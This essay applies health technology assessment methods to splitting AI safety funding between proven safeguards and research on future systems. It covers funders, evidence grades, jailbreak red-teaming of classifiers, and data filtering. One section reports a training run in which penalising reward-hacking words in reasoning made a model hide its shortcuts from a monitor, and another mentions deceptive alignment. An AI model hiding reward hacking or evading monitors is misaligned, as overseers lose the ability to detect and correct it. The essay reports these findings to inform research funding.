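# Dividing AI safety funding between proven safeguards and research on future systems: methods from health technology assessment

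## The funding choice and the methods health systems use for similar ones

AI safety is the work of preventing serious harm from artificial intelligence, whether from misuse, accidents, or systems that act against their makers' intentions. Foundations, wealthy donors, companies and governments fund this work, and they have to decide how to divide their money between safeguards for current systems and research on much more capable systems that nobody has built yet. Researchers can measure the effects of the safeguards, but any benefit from the research on future systems lies in the future and may never come.

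Health services have dealt with a similar problem for decades. With a fixed budget, they must choose between treatments with a long record and new ones that might do far more good, or none. Many countries make this choice through health technology assessment (HTA), the formal comparison of a treatment's benefits, costs and uncertainties to decide whether a health system should pay for it. HTA includes methods for grading evidence, estimating what other care a purchase displaces, judging when more evidence is worth waiting for, and approving a treatment in stages. These methods are relevant to AI safety, although medicine has data for them that AI safety mostly lacks.

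### Two grants

Suppose a foundation receives two applications. In one, engineers want to improve a chatbot's filter, a small AI model that reads each request before the chatbot answers and blocks any that seek help with, say, growing a dangerous virus. In the other, mathematicians want three years of salaries to work on a theory of how to align AI systems that surpass people at every task. Aligning a system means making it pursue what its designers intend.

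The foundation can check the filter within weeks. Testers write several thousand dangerous requests and several thousand harmless ones, run the chatbot with and without the filter, and count how many dangerous requests get through and how many harmless ones the filter blocks. The foundation can't test the theory this way. The theory can avert harm only if superhuman systems arrive, they would be dangerous without it, the mathematicians get it right, and developers use it. The grant probably averts nothing if any of these conditions fails, but it could matter far more than any filter if they all hold.

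The filter is an example of a near-term safeguard, which reduces harm from existing AI systems and has an effect researchers can measure now. The theory is an example of future-systems research, which aims to make later, much more capable AI systems safe and has benefits nobody can observe yet. A project's category depends on what evidence a funder can get before paying, so it can change as systems and tests improve.

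Many projects fall between these two categories. Interpretability research, the study of what happens inside an AI model as it works, can expose faults in current models and may also be necessary for checking later ones. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in the company OpenAI, groups independent testing, industry standards and foundational research under one heading, "AI Model Safety". Other funders back whole organisations. The research group FAR.AI announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that several foundations had committed money in 2025 to expand its research and its work on bringing people into the field. Such commitments do not show how much of the money will go to today's systems and how much to later ones.

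### Who gives the money

The funding platform Manifund keeps a public list of the main philanthropic funders, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). The table below uses its figures as of November 1, 2026. Every figure for 2026 is a forecast, plan or estimate, and the last column gives the basis for each.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $409M | $1B | 2025: public grant lists, without unpublished grants. 2026: its plan for catastrophic risks |
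| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | 2026: Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy (adviser to large donors) | $60M | $200M | 2025: a staff member's figure. 2026: a target from hiring materials since taken down |
| Macroscopic (Swiss nonprofit) | $30M | $100M | 2025: a forum page. 2026: its own upper limit, for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation (pools money from donors in several countries) | no figure | $100M | 2026: a plan in a job posting |
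| Survival and Flourishing Fund (mainly Jaan Tallinn's money) | $35M | $64M | Its published totals and recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons (joint grant rounds, new in 2026) | $0 | $45M | 2026: its own forecast for the first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | $40M | 2025: Manifund's estimate. 2026: private communication |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | 2025: its announcement. 2026: Manifund's estimate |

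Four smaller funders on the list expect to give between $4 million and $11 million each in 2026. The rows add up to about $570 million for 2025 and about $1.85 billion for 2026. Both totals are somewhat too high because they count some money twice, as when Coefficient Giving pays an organisation that then makes its own grants. They leave out most government money and what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

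Even the figures for money already given depend on what one counts. The $409 million for Coefficient Giving combines two of its funds, one of which covers catastrophic risks more broadly. Coefficient's own count for 2025, which Manifund also reports, is $351 million across technical AI safety, security and building up the field. The OpenAI Foundation's zero refers to AI safety alone. The foundation did launch a $50 million fund for community nonprofits that year, according to its *Supporting Communities* (2026). Its $250 million for 2026 is among the least certain numbers in the table. In June the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, but by November it had not published a list of them.

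In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (September 2026), Stan wrote that the stock-market listings of two AI companies could lead to $40 billion a year in AI safety funding, more than twenty times the 2026 total. The amount would depend on share prices and on what shareholders do with their gains. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public on November 19 (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, November 2026).

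Manifund sorts AI safety funding by funder and does not separate near-term safeguards from research on future systems. Many grants pay for both, so anyone estimating the split would have to judge how to divide almost every large grant.

### How a health system compares treatments

In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) compares treatments and advises the National Health Service (NHS) on which to fund. It evaluates around 70 treatments a year and recommends 91 percent of them. The share is this high partly because companies know the rules in advance and can lower their prices to meet them.

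Analysts begin an appraisal by specifying the patients, the new treatment, and what those patients would receive without it. They then collect evidence, ideally from randomised trials, which assign patients to the new or old treatment by chance. Most trials cover only a small part of patients' lives, so the analysts build a model to project costs and health over the following years and test how much the results change under different assumptions. A committee then discusses the results. *Beyond Cost-Effectiveness* (2023), the Center for Global Development's comparison of HTA with the methods of effective-altruist funders, gives this discussion some emphasis. HTA committees hear from patients and other affected groups and may consider fairness or the novelty of a treatment alongside its cost, whereas the funders had no similarly formal stage of independent discussion.

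Analysts need a common measure of health to compare treatments for different diseases. NICE uses the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is equivalent to one year of life in full health. Each year of life is weighted by its quality, where 1 stands for full health and 0 for being dead, so two years at a weight of 0.5 make one QALY. The weights come from surveys in which people value different states of health, for instance by stating how much lifespan they would give up to avoid a particular state.

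In an invented example, patients on the existing treatment live for 4 years at a quality weight of 0.5, or 2 QALYs, at a cost of £8,000 each. On the new treatment they live for 5 years at a weight of 0.7, or 3.5 QALYs, at a cost of £44,000 each. The new treatment adds 1.5 QALYs and £36,000, so the cost per QALY gained is £36,000 ÷ 1.5 = £24,000. The calculation uses only the differences between the treatments because dividing the full £44,000 by the full 3.5 QALYs would credit the new treatment with the 2 QALYs patients would have had on the existing one.

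Whether £24,000 is a good price depends on the cost-effectiveness threshold, the most a funder will pay for one unit of benefit. Take £30,000 per QALY, the middle of the range that NICE now applies. The new treatment passes. Health economists often express the same test as a net benefit, which is the benefit of an option minus the benefit its cost would have bought elsewhere:

**net benefit = benefit − (cost ÷ threshold)**

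The new treatment's net benefit is 1.5 − (36,000 ÷ 30,000) = 1.5 − 1.2 = 0.3 QALYs per patient. The £36,000 produces 1.5 QALYs when spent on the treatment, compared with 1.2 elsewhere in the health service. If the company raised its price and the extra cost rose to £54,000, that money would have produced 1.8 QALYs elsewhere. The net benefit would then be −0.3, because other patients would lose more than patients on the drug gained.

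Net benefit has two practical advantages over cost per QALY. First, it distinguishes a treatment that is cheaper and worse than the old one from a treatment that costs more and works better. The ratio can be the same positive number for both, because a saving divided by a loss of health is positive. Second, it makes uncertainty easy to handle, since analysts can calculate net benefit for each possible result and average the answers, weighted by probability. Suppose the new drug had an even chance of adding 3 QALYs or nothing. The expected gain would still be 1.5 QALYs and the expected net benefit still 0.3. A funder who goes by expected net benefit is therefore indifferent between a sure gain and a gamble with the same average, and that indifference is at issue when the gamble is a research programme.

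### Where AI safety differs from medicine

The first difference is that AI safety has no agreed unit of benefit. NICE can use QALYs to compare a hip operation with a cancer drug. A funder choosing between the filter and the theory has to compare blocked requests with a possible fall in the chance of a catastrophe. Economists who model AI risk have the same problem. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models how regulators might pace AI development. Under one policy in the model, the risk of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed, and customers lose 13 percent of five years of AI services. The paper reports these two quantities separately, without converting one into the other.

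Funders can choose a conversion rate, but their conclusions depend heavily on it. A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (OOMs are orders of magnitude, or factors of ten) gave an example in October 2025. Valuing a life at $10 million, as American cost-benefit studies commonly do, justifies spending $100,000 per person to remove a 1 percent risk of death. Yet the charities recommended by GiveWell, an evaluator that works mostly on global health, save a life for about $5,000, or one two-thousandth of that value. The same AI safety programme can therefore look worth funding at $10 million a life but not at $5,000.

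AI safety also has few trials. Researchers can run controlled tests of a filter, though they seldom measure its effect on real-world harm, but they cannot run a trial of a theory about systems that do not exist. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* treats the productivity of safety research, or how much protection a given effort provides, as unknown. The field also changes quickly. In Trazzi's (2025) forum discussion, *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Claire Zabel, then at Open Philanthropy, pointed out that one study GiveWell relies on took about eight years from start to publication. Approaches in AI safety can come into fashion and go out again in much less time, so an estimate may be out of date soon after it is finished.

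Finally, some of the outcomes that matter most may occur once or not at all. A health service treats thousands of patients and funds dozens of new drugs, so its good and bad decisions roughly even out, and doctors can see after a few years whether a drug works as well as it did in its trial. Nobody can observe the frequency of an event that has never happened, and a funder who wrongly rejects the research may not have a later round in which to correct the mistake. It is still possible to price such events. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the US government already requires insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. This would at least force people to write down their assumptions. But insurers can draw on the history of terrorist attacks, and they would have no such history for an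 AI catastrophe on the scale that worries many funders.

### What exists so far

A short search found no complete HTA-style assessment of an AI safety portfolio, which would grade the evidence for different kinds of work, put their benefits and costs on a common scale, and recommend how to divide a budget. Such an assessment may exist in private. Grantmakers do make some estimates that they don't publish. A member of Longview's staff told Trazzi that it uses cost-effectiveness estimates when it advises donors. In the same discussion, the writer Michael Dickens said that no one does for AI safety what GiveWell does for global health. Dickens thought that anyone could produce rough figures, but that they would rest on invented inputs that readers would dispute, and that different inputs would radically change the results. By April 2026 Manifund had published one analysis of this type, on people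 who make YouTube videos about AI safety, and had no others in preparation.

Economists have studied how much to spend on AI safety more than how to divide the money. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), whose title uses the slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity, finds that a planner acting for everyone would pay at least 10 percent of the world's consumption each year to avoid that risk, even on a very low estimate of the danger. Such a result supports spending much more, but it doesn't help a funder with a fixed budget choose between the filter and the theory. An October 2025 report from RAND, an American research institute, examines what must be true for measures against AI risk to justify their costs. A March 2026 summary on the discussion site Society Speaks describes another study that uses break-even analysis to work out how large the benefit of a major national investment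 in trustworthy AI would have to be to cover its cost.

Two other works address related but different questions. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models how an AI company should divide its computing power, and asks whether extra safety research should take it from serving customers or from making AI more capable. Gan treats safety research as a single item, without dividing it further. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026) uses tools also found in HTA to work out whether a company would learn enough from a trial run of an AI product to justify its cost. However, it deals with business uses of AI, where the company can observe the results.

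### A worked example

Applying all the HTA methods to one case helps show what each does. The numbers in this case are invented to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

A funder has $100 million and must give all of it to either a safeguard programme or a research programme on future systems. The safeguard programme would almost certainly avert 100 units of harm. The research programme has an 8 percent chance of averting 1,000 units and otherwise averts none, so its expected benefit is 0.08 × 1,000 = 80 units.

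A unit of benefit here is one unit of harm averted, and the safeguard programme averts one unit per $1 million. If the funder uses that price as the threshold, the $100 million must avert at least 100 units to be worth spending. The safeguard programme's net benefit is 100 − 100 = 0 units, and the research programme's is 80 − 100 = −20 units. On these figures, the funder should choose the safeguards.

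The margin is narrow, since at a probability of 10 percent the research programme would also avert 100 units on average. The example also measures harm from today's chatbots and harm from future superhuman systems on the same scale, although there is no agreed unit for comparing them. A real funder would have to defend that scale before doing the calculation.

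## How strong the evidence for near-term safeguards is

The worked example assumes that the safeguard programme is almost certain to avert 100 units of harm. A real funder would have to check how close actual safeguards come to that certainty. HTA has procedures for this kind of check, because health services need to know how far to believe the benefits that drug companies promise.

### How medicine grades evidence

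Many health agencies rate evidence with GRADE, a scheme that Guyatt, Oxman and colleagues (2008) described in *GRADE: an emerging consensus on rating quality of evidence*. Reviewers rate the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Results from randomised trials start at high, while those from observational studies, in which researchers compare people who happened to receive different treatments, start at low. Reviewers lower the rating if the studies have design flaws, contradict each other, are too small to give a precise answer, or cover patients or outcomes other than the ones that matter. They can raise it if, for example, the effect is very large.

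Each rating applies to one outcome of a treatment, so the same drug can have high-quality evidence that it lowers blood pressure and low-quality evidence that it prevents strokes.

Observational studies start with a lower rating because the people who get a treatment often differ from those who don't. For years, such studies found less heart disease among women who took hormones after the menopause. The Women's Health Initiative, an American research programme, then randomly assigned 16,608 women to a hormone combination or a placebo. In 2002 it reported 29 percent more coronary heart disease among the women on hormones. One likely reason for the earlier results is that women who chose hormones were already healthier and wealthier.

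Even a good trial may overstate how well a treatment works in ordinary use, because trial staff pick suitable patients and check that they take their pills, while patients elsewhere miss doses and have other illnesses. Researchers call the effect under trial conditions efficacy and the effect in ordinary use effectiveness, which is what a health service pays for.

Trials also often measure a surrogate outcome, which is easy to measure and stands in for the outcome that matters. Surrogates save time, but they can mislead badly. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack signal danger, so doctors used to prescribe drugs that suppressed them. Echt and colleagues (1991), in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*, reported a trial of two such drugs in patients whose irregular heartbeats the drugs had already suppressed. Of 755 patients on the drugs, 63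 died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo.

NICE accepts surrogate outcomes but asks for evidence that they are linked to the final outcome. Its methods manual ranks this evidence in three levels. The strongest comes from randomised trials in which improvements in the surrogate came with matching improvements in patients' health. A consistent association in observational studies ranks second, and a plausible biological explanation alone ranks lowest.

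Finally, reviewers ask whether a result applies in the setting where the health service will use the treatment. Results from a trial in young adults, for example, may not apply to the elderly. For AI safeguards, the problem is mostly the passage of time, since the model that researchers tested may be obsolete before a funder reads the results.

An AI filter is easier to test than a drug in one way, since researchers can run the same requests with and without it. But questions about ordinary use, surrogate outcomes and other settings are much harder to answer for AI safeguards than for drugs.

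### Filters on requests and answers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, described by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) in *Constitutional Classifiers*, are among the best-documented filters. The developers write a set of rules, the "constitution", that lists permitted and forbidden topics. For example, the rules permit explaining the properties of household chemicals but forbid helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. A language model then writes many sample requests and answers based on the rules, and the developers use these to train two classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories. One classifier reads the user's request, and the other reads the chatbot's answer as it appears and can cut it off partway.

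The safeguard is designed to stop jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get answers that a model's developers meant it to refuse. The researchers worried most about universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly all questions in a dangerous field, because someone without expertise would need reliable help with many steps to make a weapon.

Researchers ran two main tests of classifiers designed to guard a model against jailbreaks. In the first, they invited 405 people to attack the guarded model and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers estimate that participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying. Some extracted some harmful information, but nobody got all ten answers at even half the detail an unguarded model would give. In the second test, a computer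 program sent the model attacks that the developers had not used in training. The model refused over 95 percent of them with the classifiers, compared with 14 percent without.

The classifiers increased refusals on real users' traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing needs by 23.7 percent. These figures are for the improved version used in the automated test. The prototype that withstood the 405 attackers refused far more harmless requests, so the study does not show that one system achieved both the best protection and these modest increases.

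The successor system comes closer to showing that. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) used a lightweight classifier to screen everything and one that needs more compute to examine only what looked suspicious. They ran the system on real traffic without letting it affect users, and it flagged 0.05 percent of that traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, no tester found a universal jailbreak that drew out highly detailed answers to all the target questions.

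That is a fall from about 3,800 extra refusals per million requests to about 500. Both numbers include justified refusals, so they are upper limits on wrongful ones. The new system also used over 40 times less computing than an intermediate design, which used about 50 percent more than the 2025 type. If the original 23.7 percent overhead is a fair starting point, the overhead is now roughly 23.7 × 1.5 ÷ 40, or about 1 percent.

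This is strong evidence that filters make models refuse dangerous requests. The automated test included a proper comparison and found a very large effect, and the traffic figures come from ordinary use. The main weakness is that Anthropic's own staff did most of the work. Drug companies also run their own trials, but regulators can inspect the data and usually require companies to register a plan in advance.

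The evidence that filters prevent real-world attacks is much weaker. Refused requests are a surrogate for prevented attacks, and the evidence linking the two is at the lowest of NICE's levels, meaning that the link is only plausible. Nobody knows how many of the people a filter blocks would have caused harm, or how many find what they want elsewhere.

A filter's block rate can also fall over time as attackers adapt. When Anthropic's testers went back to the older type of system, they found serious weaknesses. An early version of the new design had about half as many per attempt. A result such as "no universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours" therefore describes what particular people managed with the methods they knew at the time.

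### Removing dangerous material from training data

A filter runs on the developer's servers, so it offers little protection for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run elsewhere. Developers of such models can instead remove dangerous material from the training text, hoping the model never learns it.

The Chinese company Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks when training its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) reported that the release came amid concern that increasingly autonomous AI could lead to far more hacking. On Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81 percent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 percent for a version trained without the cuts, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut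 its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

This comparison is the right one for measuring the effect of the cuts, which was 9.5 percentage points. But a funder wants to know how much the cuts reduced the danger, and that depends on what else attackers can use. Moonshot reports that an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 85.7 percent on the same test. Without the cuts, an attacker who could choose between the two models would have had one that scored 90.5 percent. With the cuts, the attacker can still use DeepSeek's model, so the best available hacking score falls by only 4.8 points.

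Progress between versions was also far larger than the effect of removing the data. The previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3 percent of the tasks. Without the removal, the score would have risen by 57.2 points. The removal cancelled about a sixth of that increase, and the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as Kimi K3.

All these scores come from one test by the company that made the model. American and British government institutes have independently examined Kimi K3. NIST, the US standards agency, reported that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company's network, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. The institutes also found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks they set. A test of this kind on K3.1 Pro with and without the cuts would be much better evidence than Moonshot's score, because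 a real intruder has to complete many steps in sequence.

Studies of biology data have used smaller models, which are cheap enough to train several times. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) from scratch, with and without text relevant to biological threats. Filtering out this text greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the subject, with no measurable loss of unrelated abilities. The reduction also withstood considerable retraining, far more than attempts to suppress the knowledge after training did.

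Researchers at Anthropic found a smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). Their filter lowered a model's score on multiple-choice questions about weapons from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing would give 25 percent, so the filter cut the model's margin over chance by about a third.

Biology may suit this method better than hacking does. A model can be good at programming without having read about biological viruses. But finding a flaw in software draws on much the same skills as writing software, and a company that sells a coding model can't remove those skills. This is only a possible explanation for Moonshot's modest result, since the studies used different models and tests.

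### How much harm there is to avert

Blocking or removing dangerous help averts harm only if the help would have worked. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such help works in a randomised trial, a design familiar to HTA reviewers but rare in AI safety. They registered their main outcome in advance, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

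The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the leading AI models of mid-2025 as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked without instruction on tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus. The main outcome was whether a participant succeeded at all three central tasks.

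Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) succeeded. AI made no detectable difference on this outcome.

The AI group did somewhat better on less important outcomes. In that group, 68.8 percent succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance by the usual standard. The AI group also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of 22 steps. After the trial, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

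The range is wide because so few people finished. The researchers planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A GRADE assessment would lower the rating for imprecision because the result is compatible with AI giving either no help or a lot of help.

The estimate limits what any filter could have achieved in this setting. If AI multiplies success by 1.42, then 0.42 of every 1.42 successes among AI users, or 30 percent, are due to AI. A perfect filter would prevent those and leave the rest. The share is 62 percent at the top of the range, but at the bottom AI users do worse than people without AI, so a filter would prevent no successes.

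This makes it possible to sketch how a block rate turns into harm averted:

**share of harm averted = share due to AI help × share of that help blocked × share of blocked users who find no substitute**

If the first quantity is 30 percent, the second is 95 percent and the third is 50 percent, a number invented for illustration, their product is 0.30 × 0.95 × 0.50, or about 14 percent. The real figure could be well above or below this, because the trial measured laboratory tasks rather than attacks and the 95 percent comes from automated tests. On these assumptions, a funder who read "blocks 95 percent" as "averts 95 percent of the harm" would greatly overestimate the benefit.

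The trial also casts doubt on written tests as a surrogate. The researchers chose models that did well on biology benchmarks, some of which compare models with experts, but beginners using those models did hardly any better in the laboratory. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Watching someone handle cells may teach things that text does not. Studies of data filtering that rely on exam questions could therefore overstate how much danger filtering removes, at least where beginners are concerned.

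This evidence can't reassure a funder about later models or more skilled users. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as a worst case. Their participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture to the model. The models they used are more than a year old.

### Ordinary security practice

Some of the most useful safeguards against AI-assisted attacks are ordinary security practices that have little to do with AI. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the government agency that advises on computer security, reported that attacks by people using AI tools had risen markedly since September. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026), the agency considered these attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not a new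 kind of attack. It said good security practice would prevent nearly all the ones it had seen.

By strict standards this is weak evidence, because it is an expert judgement about a series of cases with no comparison group, and the agency can judge only the attacks it knows about. Unlike a block rate, however, it concerns recent, real attacks on organisations. Some of the individual practices have also been studied for years.

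Two-step login, which asks for a code or a device as well as a password, has some of the best results. Meyer, Romero and colleagues (2023) estimated in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* that it cut the risk of a break-in by more than 99 percent for the Microsoft business accounts they studied. The study is observational, and people who turn on two-step login may be more careful in other ways. But carefulness alone is unlikely to explain a hundredfold difference, and GRADE lets reviewers raise the rating of evidence in cases like this.

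Training staff to recognise fraudulent emails is just as common and seems to do much less. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, ran a randomised experiment over eight months with more than 19,500 employees of a Californian hospital system. Trained employees fell for simulated fraudulent emails only about 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. Some of the measures that count as "good security practice" thus work far better than others, so a funder would need to assess them separately.

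The agency's statement also describes what good practice would do if organisations followed it, and many don't. This is the gap between efficacy and effectiveness again. The measures exist and are often cheap, so a grant would mostly pay for getting hospitals, small companies and local governments to adopt them. Its success would depend on how many did so because of the grant, and a funder can't estimate that from the evidence on two-step login.

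### A surrogate that improved while behaviour got worse

A funder who can't observe the final outcome may be tempted to pay for progress on whatever they can measure. A training run at Google shows how this can go wrong.

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of problems such as reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut that earns a high score in training without doing the task properly. For example, a model might make a program pass its tests without fixing the bug. If the model mentions the shortcut in its reasoning, a monitor can catch it.

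Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any model the company released, in which a penalty for shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. Words associated with reward hacking became 61 percent less frequent during training, according to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Anyone judging the model's safety by those words would have seen a large improvement.

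Signs of hacking in the model's actual solutions rose by 26 percent, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty made the model mention them less often.

We can roughly estimate what a monitor would have missed by assuming that the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and that the 26 percent rise in signs of hacking meant 26 percent more shortcuts.

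| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

The total number of shortcuts rose by a quarter and the number of hidden ones quadrupled, but someone who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would report a fall of about 10 percent.

The heart drugs failed because they did something harmful besides steadying the heartbeat. Here the training acted on the surrogate itself, so the model could reduce the penalty by leaving out the words while still using the shortcut. This was a single small run, so the exact percentages may not hold for other models. But the same problem could affect grants if a funder pays a team according to its block rate on a fixed list of attacks. The team can raise the rate by preparing for that list, and the rate will gradually stop measuring general protection.

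In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that safety measures that rely on a model's behaviour are not robust to failures like deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and testing while pursuing other aims. If a model did this, good test results would be weak evidence of how it would behave later, however many tests the developers ran. This matters less for a filter that keeps beginners from getting weapons advice than for training meant to make the model itself trustworthy.

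### Which safeguards are proven

The ratings below apply GRADE to these studies, though another reviewer might set some ratings one level higher or lower. They separate the effect researchers measured from the reduction in harm a funder wants.

| Safeguard | Measured effect | Systems tested | Evidence for that effect | Evidence for less real-world harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers | Model refuses requests for weapons help | Claude models of 2024 and 2025 | High for known attacks, moderate for new ones | Very low |
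| Removing biology data | Model knows less about biological threats | Small research models of 2025 | Moderate | Very low |
| Removing hacking data | Model solves fewer hacking tasks | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 2026 | Low | Very low |
| Two-step login | Fewer break-ins to accounts | Business accounts in 2023, before the recent rise in AI-assisted attacks | Moderate | Moderate, for this type of break-in |

A low rating means further studies could easily change the answer, and a safeguard may still work well even if the evidence for it is rated very low. How much evidence a government or funder should require before acting is a separate dispute.

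Two-step login is the only safeguard in the table whose measured effect is a reduction in harm. A funder can be fairly sure that the others will produce more refusals or lower test scores, on models that companies are already replacing, but has to estimate how much harm this prevents. The worked example doesn't need this estimate because the safeguard programme's 100 units are already units of harm. A real programme built on filters would need a range around that number, and the trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that the range should include zero for beginners using mid-2025 models.

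## Estimating the benefit of research that has not yet paid off

The research programme in the worked example has an 8 percent chance of averting 1,000 units of harm, and a funder cannot test either number in advance. Companies that develop medical devices have a similar problem, because they must decide whether to invest in a product years before doctors can try it on patients. HTA has a method for that stage.

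### The most a product could be worth

In headroom analysis, analysts assume that an unfinished product will work as well as its developers hope, and calculate the most a health service could then afford to pay for it. If the product would cost more than that to make, the company should drop it, because even complete success would not be enough. Girling, Lilford and colleagues (2015), in *Headroom Approach to Device Development*, define the headroom as the net benefit the health service would get if the device were free:

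**headroom = threshold × QALYs gained + savings elsewhere in the health service**

One example is a stapling device for haemorrhoid surgery, which reached British hospitals in 1998. Analysts later estimated how much the device could have been worth, based on what people knew in 1995. It was expected to save 90 percent of patients two days in hospital at £300 a day, or £540 per patient on average. Less pain and faster healing would add about 0.009 QALYs, worth £180 at a threshold of £20,000 per QALY. The headroom was therefore about £720 per patient. By 2007 the device sold for £420 and NICE recommended it.

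The same analysts tested the method on 20 past products. It would have passed 92 percent of the products that the NHS later adopted, and the NHS did not adopt 67 percent of the products that the method would have rejected. With only 20 products, that means the method would have rejected three, including one that the NHS adopted, and passed five or six that the NHS did not adopt. The method is a loose filter that removes a few poor prospects and passes most other products.

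Girling and colleagues recommend deliberately optimistic assumptions at the start, when little money is at stake and a company can still stop later. Their example is an imaginary heart implant that costs £5,000 to make and adds £3,000 to each patient's care. Half the experts expect it to add 0.5 QALYs, worth £15,000 at a threshold of £30,000 per QALY, and the other half expect no benefit. The headroom, which is the value of the health gain minus the added cost of care, is £12,000 if the optimists are right and minus £3,000 if the pessimists are. The average, £4,500, is less than the cost of making the implant, so a company that had to decide immediately would give up. But a company that can run a trial first has an even chance of earning £7,000 per implant, and can otherwise stop before making any.

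This argument for optimism works only if the trial can show who is right. If no feasible study could do that, waiting has no value and the company should use its best estimate.

At the funder's threshold of $1 million per unit, the research programme's 1,000 units give it a headroom of $1,000 million, well above its cost of $100 million, so it passes. A programme with the same cost that could avert only 60 units, even if everything went well, would have a headroom of $60 million, and the funder could reject it without estimating its chance of success.

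Few proposals for future-systems research will fail this test, because almost anyone can describe their goal as preventing a catastrophe. The test becomes more demanding if the funder counts only the harm that the proposed research would remove. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, divides the risks of advanced AI into misuse by people, misalignment, honest mistakes by AI systems, and structural risks that arise from many people and systems interacting. A complete theory of alignment would leave much of the misuse and most of the structural risk in place. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) disputes both that researchers can solve alignment and that a solution would be enough. An insufficient solution would lower the ceiling on the research's benefit, and if no solution exists, the chance of reaching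 that ceiling is zero.

Dividing the cost by the headroom gives the lowest chance of success that would justify the grant. Here that is 100 ÷ 1,000, or 10 percent, the same break-even point as before. *The potential of real-time analytics to improve care for mechanically ventilated patients*, an early evaluation in intensive care, also kept the chance of success separate from the other inputs and ran its model with a 10, a 30 and a 50 percent chance that the treatment works.

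### Breaking the chance into steps

A funder can estimate the chance of success by listing what has to happen. In the worked example there are three steps:

- the research answers its question (0.5)
- the answer holds for later, more capable systems (0.4)
- developers adopt it (0.4)

Multiplying them gives 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.08, or 8 percent.

Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. The last one is the chance that developers adopt an answer that is correct and works on their systems. The adoption rate for all safety papers would probably be too low an estimate of this chance, because some of the many papers that developers ignore are wrong or would not work on their systems.

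The benefit of the alignment theory in the first section also depends on superhuman systems arriving and being dangerous without it. The 1,000 units must therefore be an average over futures with and without such systems. A funder who also added these conditions to the chain would count them twice.

The table shows what happens to the expected benefit if each probability is 0.1 higher or lower.

| What changes | 0.1 lower | As given | 0.1 higher |
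|---|---|---|---|
| Research answers its question | 64 units | 80 units | 96 units |
| Answer holds for later systems | 60 units | 80 units | 100 units |
| Developers adopt it | 60 units | 80 units | 100 units |
| All three | 36 units | 80 units | 150 units |

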